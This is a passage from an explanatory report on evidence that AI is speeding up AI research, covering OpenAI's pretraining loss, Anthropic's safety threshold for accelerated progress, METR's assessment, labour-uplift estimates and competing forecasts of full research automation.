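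|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% |
| Model that began to produce major results in mathematics | 0.76 | 47% |

The figures in the second column are from overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026).

In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, a paper for METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to the data. The loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. The step from 0.91 to 0.76 would take almost seven years at the old rate and less than one at the new rate.

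A scaling law predicts the opposite, that the falls should get smaller if compute grows steadily. Either OpenAI's pretraining compute grew much faster in 2026 or its methods improved much faster. The published data do not include the compute used for each model, so we cannot tell which. Raschka would like to see the same graph with compute on the horizontal axis.

Much of the factor of seven also comes from the slow period before it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that GPT-5.2 was hardly better at prediction than GPT-4, which was almost three years older. OpenAI made most of its progress in those years through post-training and reasoning. GPT-4.5, an unusually large model, had about the same loss as the later GPT-5.5, so OpenAI could evidently have lowered the loss sooner by building larger models. Some of the improvement in 2026 may therefore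 come from renewed investment in pretraining.

The measurement is also in doubt. OpenAI changed its tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and the figures may not correct for this. Longer tokens are harder to predict, so an uncorrected change would make the middle of the record look flatter than it was. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, suspects that the shape of the curve is an artefact. Mowshowitz doubts this but adds that OpenAI admits the test set is small. The test set consists of code, so training on a larger share of code could also lower the loss without improving the model as much elsewhere.

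Pretraining loss captures only part of AI progress, so a sevenfold change in the loss does not mean that AI as a whole is improving seven times as fast. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* compared open-weight reasoning models whose base models predicted text equally well. Their scores on Epoch AI's index still rose 52% as fast as those of the best open models (interval 35% to 75%). About half of the progress in open models therefore came from outside pretraining.

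OpenAI's record makes it harder to dismiss the acceleration at Anthropic as the result of one company adopting reasoning training late, because OpenAI also sped up in a part of the work that reasoning training does not affect. OpenAI's record contains no direct evidence that AI caused the speedup. Pachocki wrote that AI could conceivably produce an avalanche of pretraining advances, like the one in mathematics, as soon as 2027, but this forecast does not establish how much of the 2026 improvement came from AI.

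### Anthropic's threshold

Whether progress has doubled matters to Anthropic because its safety policy contains a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, summarises the two conditions in the version that took effect in July 2026:

1. Anthropic observes or expects overall progress in capabilities to be twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research.
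2. The increase is plausibly due to AI automating the research, and not to faster growth in compute or other inputs.

Anthropic's public risk report of August 2026 described the speed-up of its research as significant but less than twofold. METR also read a private version, which was less definite. Brinsa reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below twofold. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but considered a true figure above two plausible. METR calculated from numbers in the private version that one leading indicator implied a 1.97-fold speed-up, and suggested that "roughly two" would have informed readers better than "less than two".

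METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe. But it said they had plausibly already crossed the threshold, which is meant as an early warning.

Anthropic changed its position within days. In early November it wrote in a prospectus that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 9 November, in the documentation for Claude Mythos 5.2, it wrote that it did not think the model had met the threshold, though this was uncertain. On 10 November it stated in an amended prospectus that the company had met it. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, argues that the last two statements are compatible, because the first is about a single model and the second is about the expected course of the company's research.

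The company said it based the announcement on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, "rather than on what we have observed from current models". Its policy allows this because it requires only that the company expect a doubling. The announcement therefore doesn't independently confirm that progress had already doubled, but it does show that people with access to the unredacted data expected the acceleration to last. Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for the policy, wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and that it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up the research.

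### From twice the progress to ten times the labour

Cotra calculated that if AI has doubled overall progress, it must be speeding up researchers by well over a factor of two, because their labour is only one of the inputs to progress. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the redacted evidence.

**From overall progress to algorithms.** Effective compute is training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency, so its growth rate is the sum of theirs. If each contributed half of past progress and only algorithmic progress sped up, doubling the total from 1 to 2 would require the algorithmic contribution to rise from 0.5 to 1.5, a threefold speedup. If algorithms had contributed two thirds, the required speedup would be 2.5 times. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3, partly because AI may not have caused all of the acceleration.

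Cotra assumes a Cobb-Douglas formula that gives equal weight to labour and compute for experiments. If experiment compute stays fixed, research output grows with the square root of labour, so two to three times the output requires 4 to 9 times the labour.

Faster research uses up the easy ideas faster, so the labour uplift has to keep growing to maintain the new pace. Cotra estimates that the uplift needed now, several months into the acceleration, is perhaps 10, but stresses that it could be substantially more or less.

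The result is very sensitive to the starting speed-up. The table shows the first two steps repeated for several values in METR's range, assuming half of past progress came from algorithms. The last column gives experiment compute a weight of two thirds, its share of research spending according to Ho and Whitfill.

| Overall speed-up due to AI | Speed-up of algorithmic progress | Labour uplift, equal weights | Labour uplift, compute two thirds |
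|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 1.6 | 2.6 | 4.1 |
| 1.4 | 1.8 | 3.2 | 5.8 |
| 1.8 | 2.6 | 6.8 | 18 |
| 2 | 3 | 9 | 27 |
| 3 | 5 | 25 | 125 |

The row for 1.8 assumes that progress doubled and that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration, which is METR's guess. A speed-up of 1.4, METR's figure with all developers included, would require an uplift of only about three before any allowance for used-up ideas, even if AI had caused all of it. So the published data are compatible with uplifts that differ by a factor of almost ten, even if the rest of the model is correct.

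The first step also assumes that if the slope on the index doubles, growth in effective compute has doubled. The index has no natural unit, so this may not be true at the top of the scale, where the recent models are.

The second step depends on how well labour can replace experiments. With equal weights and an elasticity of substitution of 0.83 instead of 1, tripling research output would take about 12 times the labour instead of 9. With an elasticity of 0.5, tripling output would be impossible, because even unlimited labour could only double it. If METR is right about both the speed-up and its cause, a severe shortage of compute for experiments has not held Anthropic back so far. But the company may have devoted more compute to experiments, which would reduce the labour needed. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the explanation, but training compute is not quite the same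 as compute for experiments. AI could also reduce the compute that experiments need, as AlphaEvolve did for Gemini's training, and this too would lower the required uplift.

The third step's allowance for used-up ideas can be checked roughly. Suppose algorithmic efficiency normally grows 2.5-fold a year, and each doubling of efficiency makes further progress twice as hard. Three months at triple speed add six extra months of progress, which multiplies efficiency by a further 1.58. To keep up, research output must rise by the same factor and labour by its square, 2.5, which raises an uplift of 9 to about 22. If algorithmic progress had only doubled in speed, the uplift would rise from 4 to about 6. Cotra's figure of 10 lies between these two results, but a longer period of fast progress would raise both considerably.

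Cotra finds some support in reports from Anthropic's staff. In informal emoji polls on the company's Slack channels in October, they estimated on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast. METR treated these polls as very loose evidence. The polls concern people's own work, which is the right quantity to compare with the labour uplift, but they rely on self-reports of the kind that proved unreliable in METR's trial. Programmers in that trial misjudged their speed by a factor of about 1.5. An error of that size would still leave an uplift of about eight, but people may misjudge a large speed-up by a different factor than a small one.

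## Forecasts of full automation and how earlier ones fared

Forecasts of full automation concern when a company would no longer need human researchers to develop its AI. A company whose AI makes its researchers several times as fast has not reached that point, because it still needs them. Forecasters define the point differently, so two people who name different years may not disagree. Several older forecasts were fairly clear and gave a date, and enough time has passed to check them.

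### Automating a step and automating the job

In 2017, Sundar Pichai hoped that hundreds of thousands of developers would be able to design their own neural networks within three to five years. He based this hope on Google's early results with neural architecture search. By 2018, DARTS could run such searches with little computing power, so the technical part came true well before 2022. But most developers could adapt a network that someone else had trained, so designing one was not their main obstacle. The AutoML users in Xin and colleagues' 2021 study still framed their problems and collected most of their data by hand.

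A forecast about programmers had a similar outcome. According to Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, predicted in 2025 that AI could be writing all code within a year and would eventually make human engineers unnecessary. In September 2026 the Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, a sceptic about sudden change, granted that AI now wrote practically all the code at many companies. But these companies still needed engineers and released software only moderately faster, and it was unclear whether users were any better off. Amodei gave no date for engineers becoming unnecessary, so that may still happen, but it did not follow as quickly as many people had expected once AI wrote the code.

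### Milestones that came early

Other forecasts erred in the opposite direction. In 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed almost 3,000 AI researchers. Their combined answers gave a 50% chance that AI could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047, and a 50% chance that every occupation could be fully automated by 2116. The two questions describe nearly the same situation, so the 69-year gap suggests the researchers had no firm view of either.

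They were also too cautious about a milestone close to their own work. Transformer reports that they gave AI a 50% chance of downloading and fine-tuning an open language model on its own by 2028. Agents in PostTrainBench were doing this by March 2026, though reaching one milestone early does not prove that a 50% forecast was wrong.

Newer evidence of researchers' views is thinner. *Where I stand on RSI* (recursive self-improvement; Lambert, 2026) includes an AI-written summary of an interview with three researchers. John Schulman expected AI to make AI researchers ten times as productive in about two years, while Charlie O'Neill expected this to take five to ten years. Weeks later, Anthropic's staff estimated in informal polls that AI already made them about 12 times as fast. Either the staff were far too optimistic, or the two groups meant different things by productivity.

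Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research expected a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, according to Mowshowitz. METR's later figures for Anthropic imply that AI produced a speed-up of about 1.8 times, which is roughly three to five times the extra progress Greenblatt expected. However, METR would not have been surprised by a total speed-up of 1.3 times. If AI accounted for 80% of that increase, as METR guessed, its contribution would fall within Greenblatt's range.

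Nathan Lambert had been more cautious still, predicting in a 2025 Interconnects essay that AI would make a lot of progress but that there would be no "obvious acceleration". METR's estimate counts against this, at least for Anthropic and for tasks with clear instructions and results.

### AI 2027

The best-known forecast of automated AI research is *AI 2027*, a scenario that Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues published in April 2025. It describes how coding agents might develop into research agents and then speed up the development of their successors until AI is superhuman. The scenario drew on trends, war games, expert feedback and experience at OpenAI. Kokotajlo and colleagues later explained that 2027 had been their single most likely year and that their median forecasts were somewhat later. The median can be later than the most likely year because a forecaster who thinks progress might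 take decades has to spread much of the probability over later years.

In February 2026, the AI Futures Project checked the 2025 predictions in its AI 2027 scenario and estimated that progress on quantitative measures had been roughly 65% as fast as predicted (*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, 2026). At that rate, a year of progress in the scenario would take about 18 months.

Nine months later the scenario looked too slow. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated from METR's report that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, which the scenario had not predicted until five months later. The two results are compatible because the first averages many measures of AI progress in 2025, while the second concerns a single quantity at one company. The second also carries over the wide uncertainty in METR's report.

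The change surprised the forecasters. Less than three months earlier, in August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) had made their timelines only slightly shorter in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. Even the most aggressive version of their model had put the probability of a speed-up of at least 1.7 by November at under 4%.

### OpenAI's research intern

In October 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said it was plausible that the company would have "an intern-level AI research assistant" by September 2026 and "a legitimate AI researcher" by March 2028, according to Ammon News' *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern* (2026). On 6 September 2026, OpenAI announced that, by its own measurements, it had reached the first goal. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defines a research intern as an AI system that works under people's direction and can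 complete clearly specified research tasks, including some that would take an experienced researcher days.

More detailed figures followed in November. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents could complete 46% of two- to four-hour research tasks without help. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks involving inference (running trained models).

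An agent that fails more than half of such tasks is unlikely to be reliable on its own at work that takes days. But OpenAI's definition allows for human direction and sets no success rate, so the company can reasonably say it met the goal. The definition is so loose that meeting it is only weak evidence of how close full automation is. The system planned for 2028 is also meant to work under human supervision, so reaching that goal would not be full automation either.

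### Jack Clark: 60% by the end of 2028

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, made one of the most explicit current forecasts in *Import AI 455* in May 2026. He gave a probability of at least 60% that AI research without human involvement would be possible by the end of 2028. The test is whether an AI system "could plausibly autonomously build its own successor". A company could have such a system without using it to build a successor, so outsiders may find it hard to tell whether Clark was right.

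The forecast rests on the combined trend of many public benchmarks, each of which Clark admits has flaws. In one benchmark, agents must reproduce the results of published papers using the papers' code. The best score on its hardest tasks rose from about 21.5% in September 2024 to 95.5% in December 2025. In a test at Anthropic, models try to speed up a small language model's training program. The average speed-up rose from 2.9 times in May 2025 to 52 times in April 2026. A person would need four to eight hours to achieve a fourfold speed-up.

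These tasks all have clear goals, whereas a researcher also has to come up with ideas. Clark did not think AI could yet invent radically new ones, but argued that it might not need to, because most AI progress comes from scaling up something that works, finding out what breaks and fixing it. Clark also looked for early signs of creativity in mathematics and found only modest ones. In one project, a Gemini model tried about 700 open problems and produced 13 solutions, one of which the mathematicians considered interesting. AI has since produced major results in mathematics, which strengthens this part of the argument, although a proof is much easier to check than an idea for training a better model.

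Clark expected a small-scale demonstration within a year or two of a model training its own successor from start to finish. Athanor partly achieved this in October 2026. Its agents post-trained a small model, but Alibaba had pretrained it and people had set the goals.

### Forecasts for 2027

METR's report led several forecasters to expect full automation sooner. Lifland and colleagues now think a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow development. They define its arrival as roughly the point at which a company would rather dismiss all its human researchers than give up its AI. Before the report, Daniel Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress among them, gave a 50% chance of this happening before 2029. The group also sees a 35% to 65% chance that AI will be better than top experts at virtually all tasks by the end of 2027.

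The table shows the dates that their methods give for a superhuman AI researcher. "Research taste" is skill at choosing which experiments to run.

| Method | Date |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent trend in AI's research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how many tasks it has automated | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growing gain in uplift per point on a capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
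| Extend the labour uplift that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Keep only the runs of the group's model that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |

These dates are less independent than they look, because most of the methods depend on METR's estimate or on data from Anthropic. The last method also keeps only runs to which the model had assigned a very low probability. If the model was wrong about the speed-up in 2026, its later predictions may be wrong too. Lifland and colleagues looked for the cause of the error but reached no firm conclusion.

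Benjamin Todd's forecast relies only on data that Anthropic publishes about its own research. Mowshowitz reports that Todd, extending those figures, expects Claude to be leading Anthropic's internal research by mid-2027 and considers near-full automation plausible by the end of that year. The data appear to come from Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which sorts research tasks by how far AI has automated them. But Narayanan points out that the share of tasks at the highest level was still 0%. That level has no trend to extend, so the forecast depends on the trends at lower levels also applying to it.

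Cotra wrote in November 2026 that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people in every domain, within a year. For example, if progress now runs at twice its old pace, and the pace doubles again after each advance that would once have taken a year, the next such advance would take six months, the one after that three months, and the next six weeks. Ten years of progress at the old pace would then fit into 12 months, compared with five years if the pace stayed at twice the old rate.

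Cotra thinks it is reasonable to assume by default that better AI will keep making researchers faster. The public data cannot show whether this will happen quickly enough for the acceleration to compound, because METR described Anthropic's recent progress with a single straight line. So far, a one-off doubling would look much like the start of a compounding acceleration.

### Lambert: self-improvement with losses

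Lambert accepts that AI is improving AI research but expects much of the gain to be lost along the way. Lambert (2026), in *Lossy self-improvement*, argued in March that self-improvement is real but does not lead to a sudden takeoff. In September, Lambert summarised the argument as three brakes:

- The research that AI can automate is too narrow to speed up overall progress massively, because scaling laws make each further improvement exponentially more expensive.
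- Each additional agent working in parallel adds less than the one before.
- Computing resources and company politics limit the development of strong models, and AI can do little about either.

The experiments with agents are evidence for the second brake. Athanor's four agents all chose the same main dataset within an hour, and three communicating copies of Malena did worse than one copy working alone. Lambert expects AI to make designing and running experiments ten times as fast in the near future, but not forming hypotheses or building intuition. Much of science is also communicating with colleagues and agreeing on standards, and people will get only slightly faster at understanding new results.

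Lambert also suspects that the competitive culture of San Francisco's AI companies leads their staff to overestimate both progress and risk, and he notes that some dangers forecast in 2023 and 2024 did not appear when predicted. Thousands of agents can produce a large but fairly predictable acceleration, which people could mistake for runaway self-improvement. Companies may also find it hard to keep devoting the same share of their growing compute to research once they have shareholders to satisfy.

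METR's report, published seven weeks later, challenges the first brake. Lambert saw AI mainly as a way to sustain progress despite rising costs, but METR found that progress had sped up and saw no obvious bottleneck in the coming year. Still, a doubling may fall short of the massive acceleration Lambert ruled out. Lambert gives no date for full automation, but says fundamental breakthroughs requiring imagination would be a reason to expect something less predictable.

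### Narayanan and Kapoor: slow change outside the laboratory

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, compares AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed society gradually as people and organisations learned to use them. "Normal" therefore does not mean unimportant. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) compares this view with AI 2027 and explains why a middle ground between the two is hard to find.

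In the latest version, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) defends the framework "unless and until" something like recursive self-improvement breaks the pattern. Narayanan takes that possibility seriously but argues that nothing a company achieves in its laboratory will suddenly put everyone out of work.

In September, Narayanan applied the argument to AI research. Narayanan argued that delegating a task to AI is not the same as automating it, that automating every task is not the same as automating the process, and that none of these guarantees faster progress. People can hand AI whatever they can specify as a task, which will leave them the work between tasks, which is essential but hard to formalise. Narayanan therefore predicts that even complete automation of tasks will not suddenly change most jobs that involve thinking.

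Narayanan also warns that individual scientists have become more productive while science as a whole has, by most measures, slowed down. AI could make this worse if everyone uses similar models and ends up with similar ideas. METR's estimate is evidence against a slowdown at Anthropic, because it measures what the models can do rather than how much the researchers produce. Narayanan could answer that progress becomes clear only in retrospect, but this makes the claim very hard to test.

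### Why the evidence does not settle the dispute

Helen Toner and colleagues ran into the same difficulty at a workshop that Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) held in July 2025. Researchers from AI companies, government officials, academics and forecasters disagreed about where automation would lead, partly because they had different models of AI research in mind. Toner and colleagues describe four:

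- **Explosion:** AI automates more and more of the research, and each improvement speeds up the next.
- **Fizzle:** automation continues, but the research yields too little to keep progress accelerating, and capabilities level off.
- **Amdahl's law:** some tasks resist automation and hold back the rest.
- **Expanding pie:** progress may be very fast, but it keeps creating new kinds of work that only people can do.

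Optimists and sceptics about full automation can each explain away evidence that seems to favour the other side. When models struggled to use a mouse and keyboard, a sceptic could conclude that they lacked general intelligence, while an optimist could blame poor software and expect rapid improvement once someone fixed it. When AI automates more tasks, an optimist expects the rest to follow. A sceptic replies that AI has automated the tasks that are easiest to describe and grade, and that progress will stop at the others. Nobody can tell in advance whether a bottleneck is absent or has not mattered yet.

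Toner and colleagues recommend collecting better indicators. One group covers general abilities: completing work that takes people months, coping with vague instructions and changing circumstances, and learning new skills on the job. Another covers increasingly advanced research skills, from engineering to running experiments, proposing ideas and finally directing whole research programmes. In January 2026 they knew of no benchmarks for the last two skills. Since data on those may appear only shortly before full automation, they suggest watching how quickly AI masters the earlier ones.

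The remaining indicators come from inside AI companies. They include how much compute goes to AI-designed experiments, how large a task staff delegate to AI, whether companies stop hiring junior engineers, and how far internal models are ahead of public ones. Some of this information is now available. Anthropic has published figures on how much of its research AI performs, how well people can oversee its agents, and how it divides its compute. METR's study included scores for unreleased models.

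Another proposed indicator is whether researchers keep having to take on new kinds of work as AI takes over the old ones. This would help show whether the range of research work is expanding or an intelligence explosion is approaching. A company that tracked only a fixed list of tasks would miss the new work, because the automated share could approach 100% while its researchers were busy with work not on the list.
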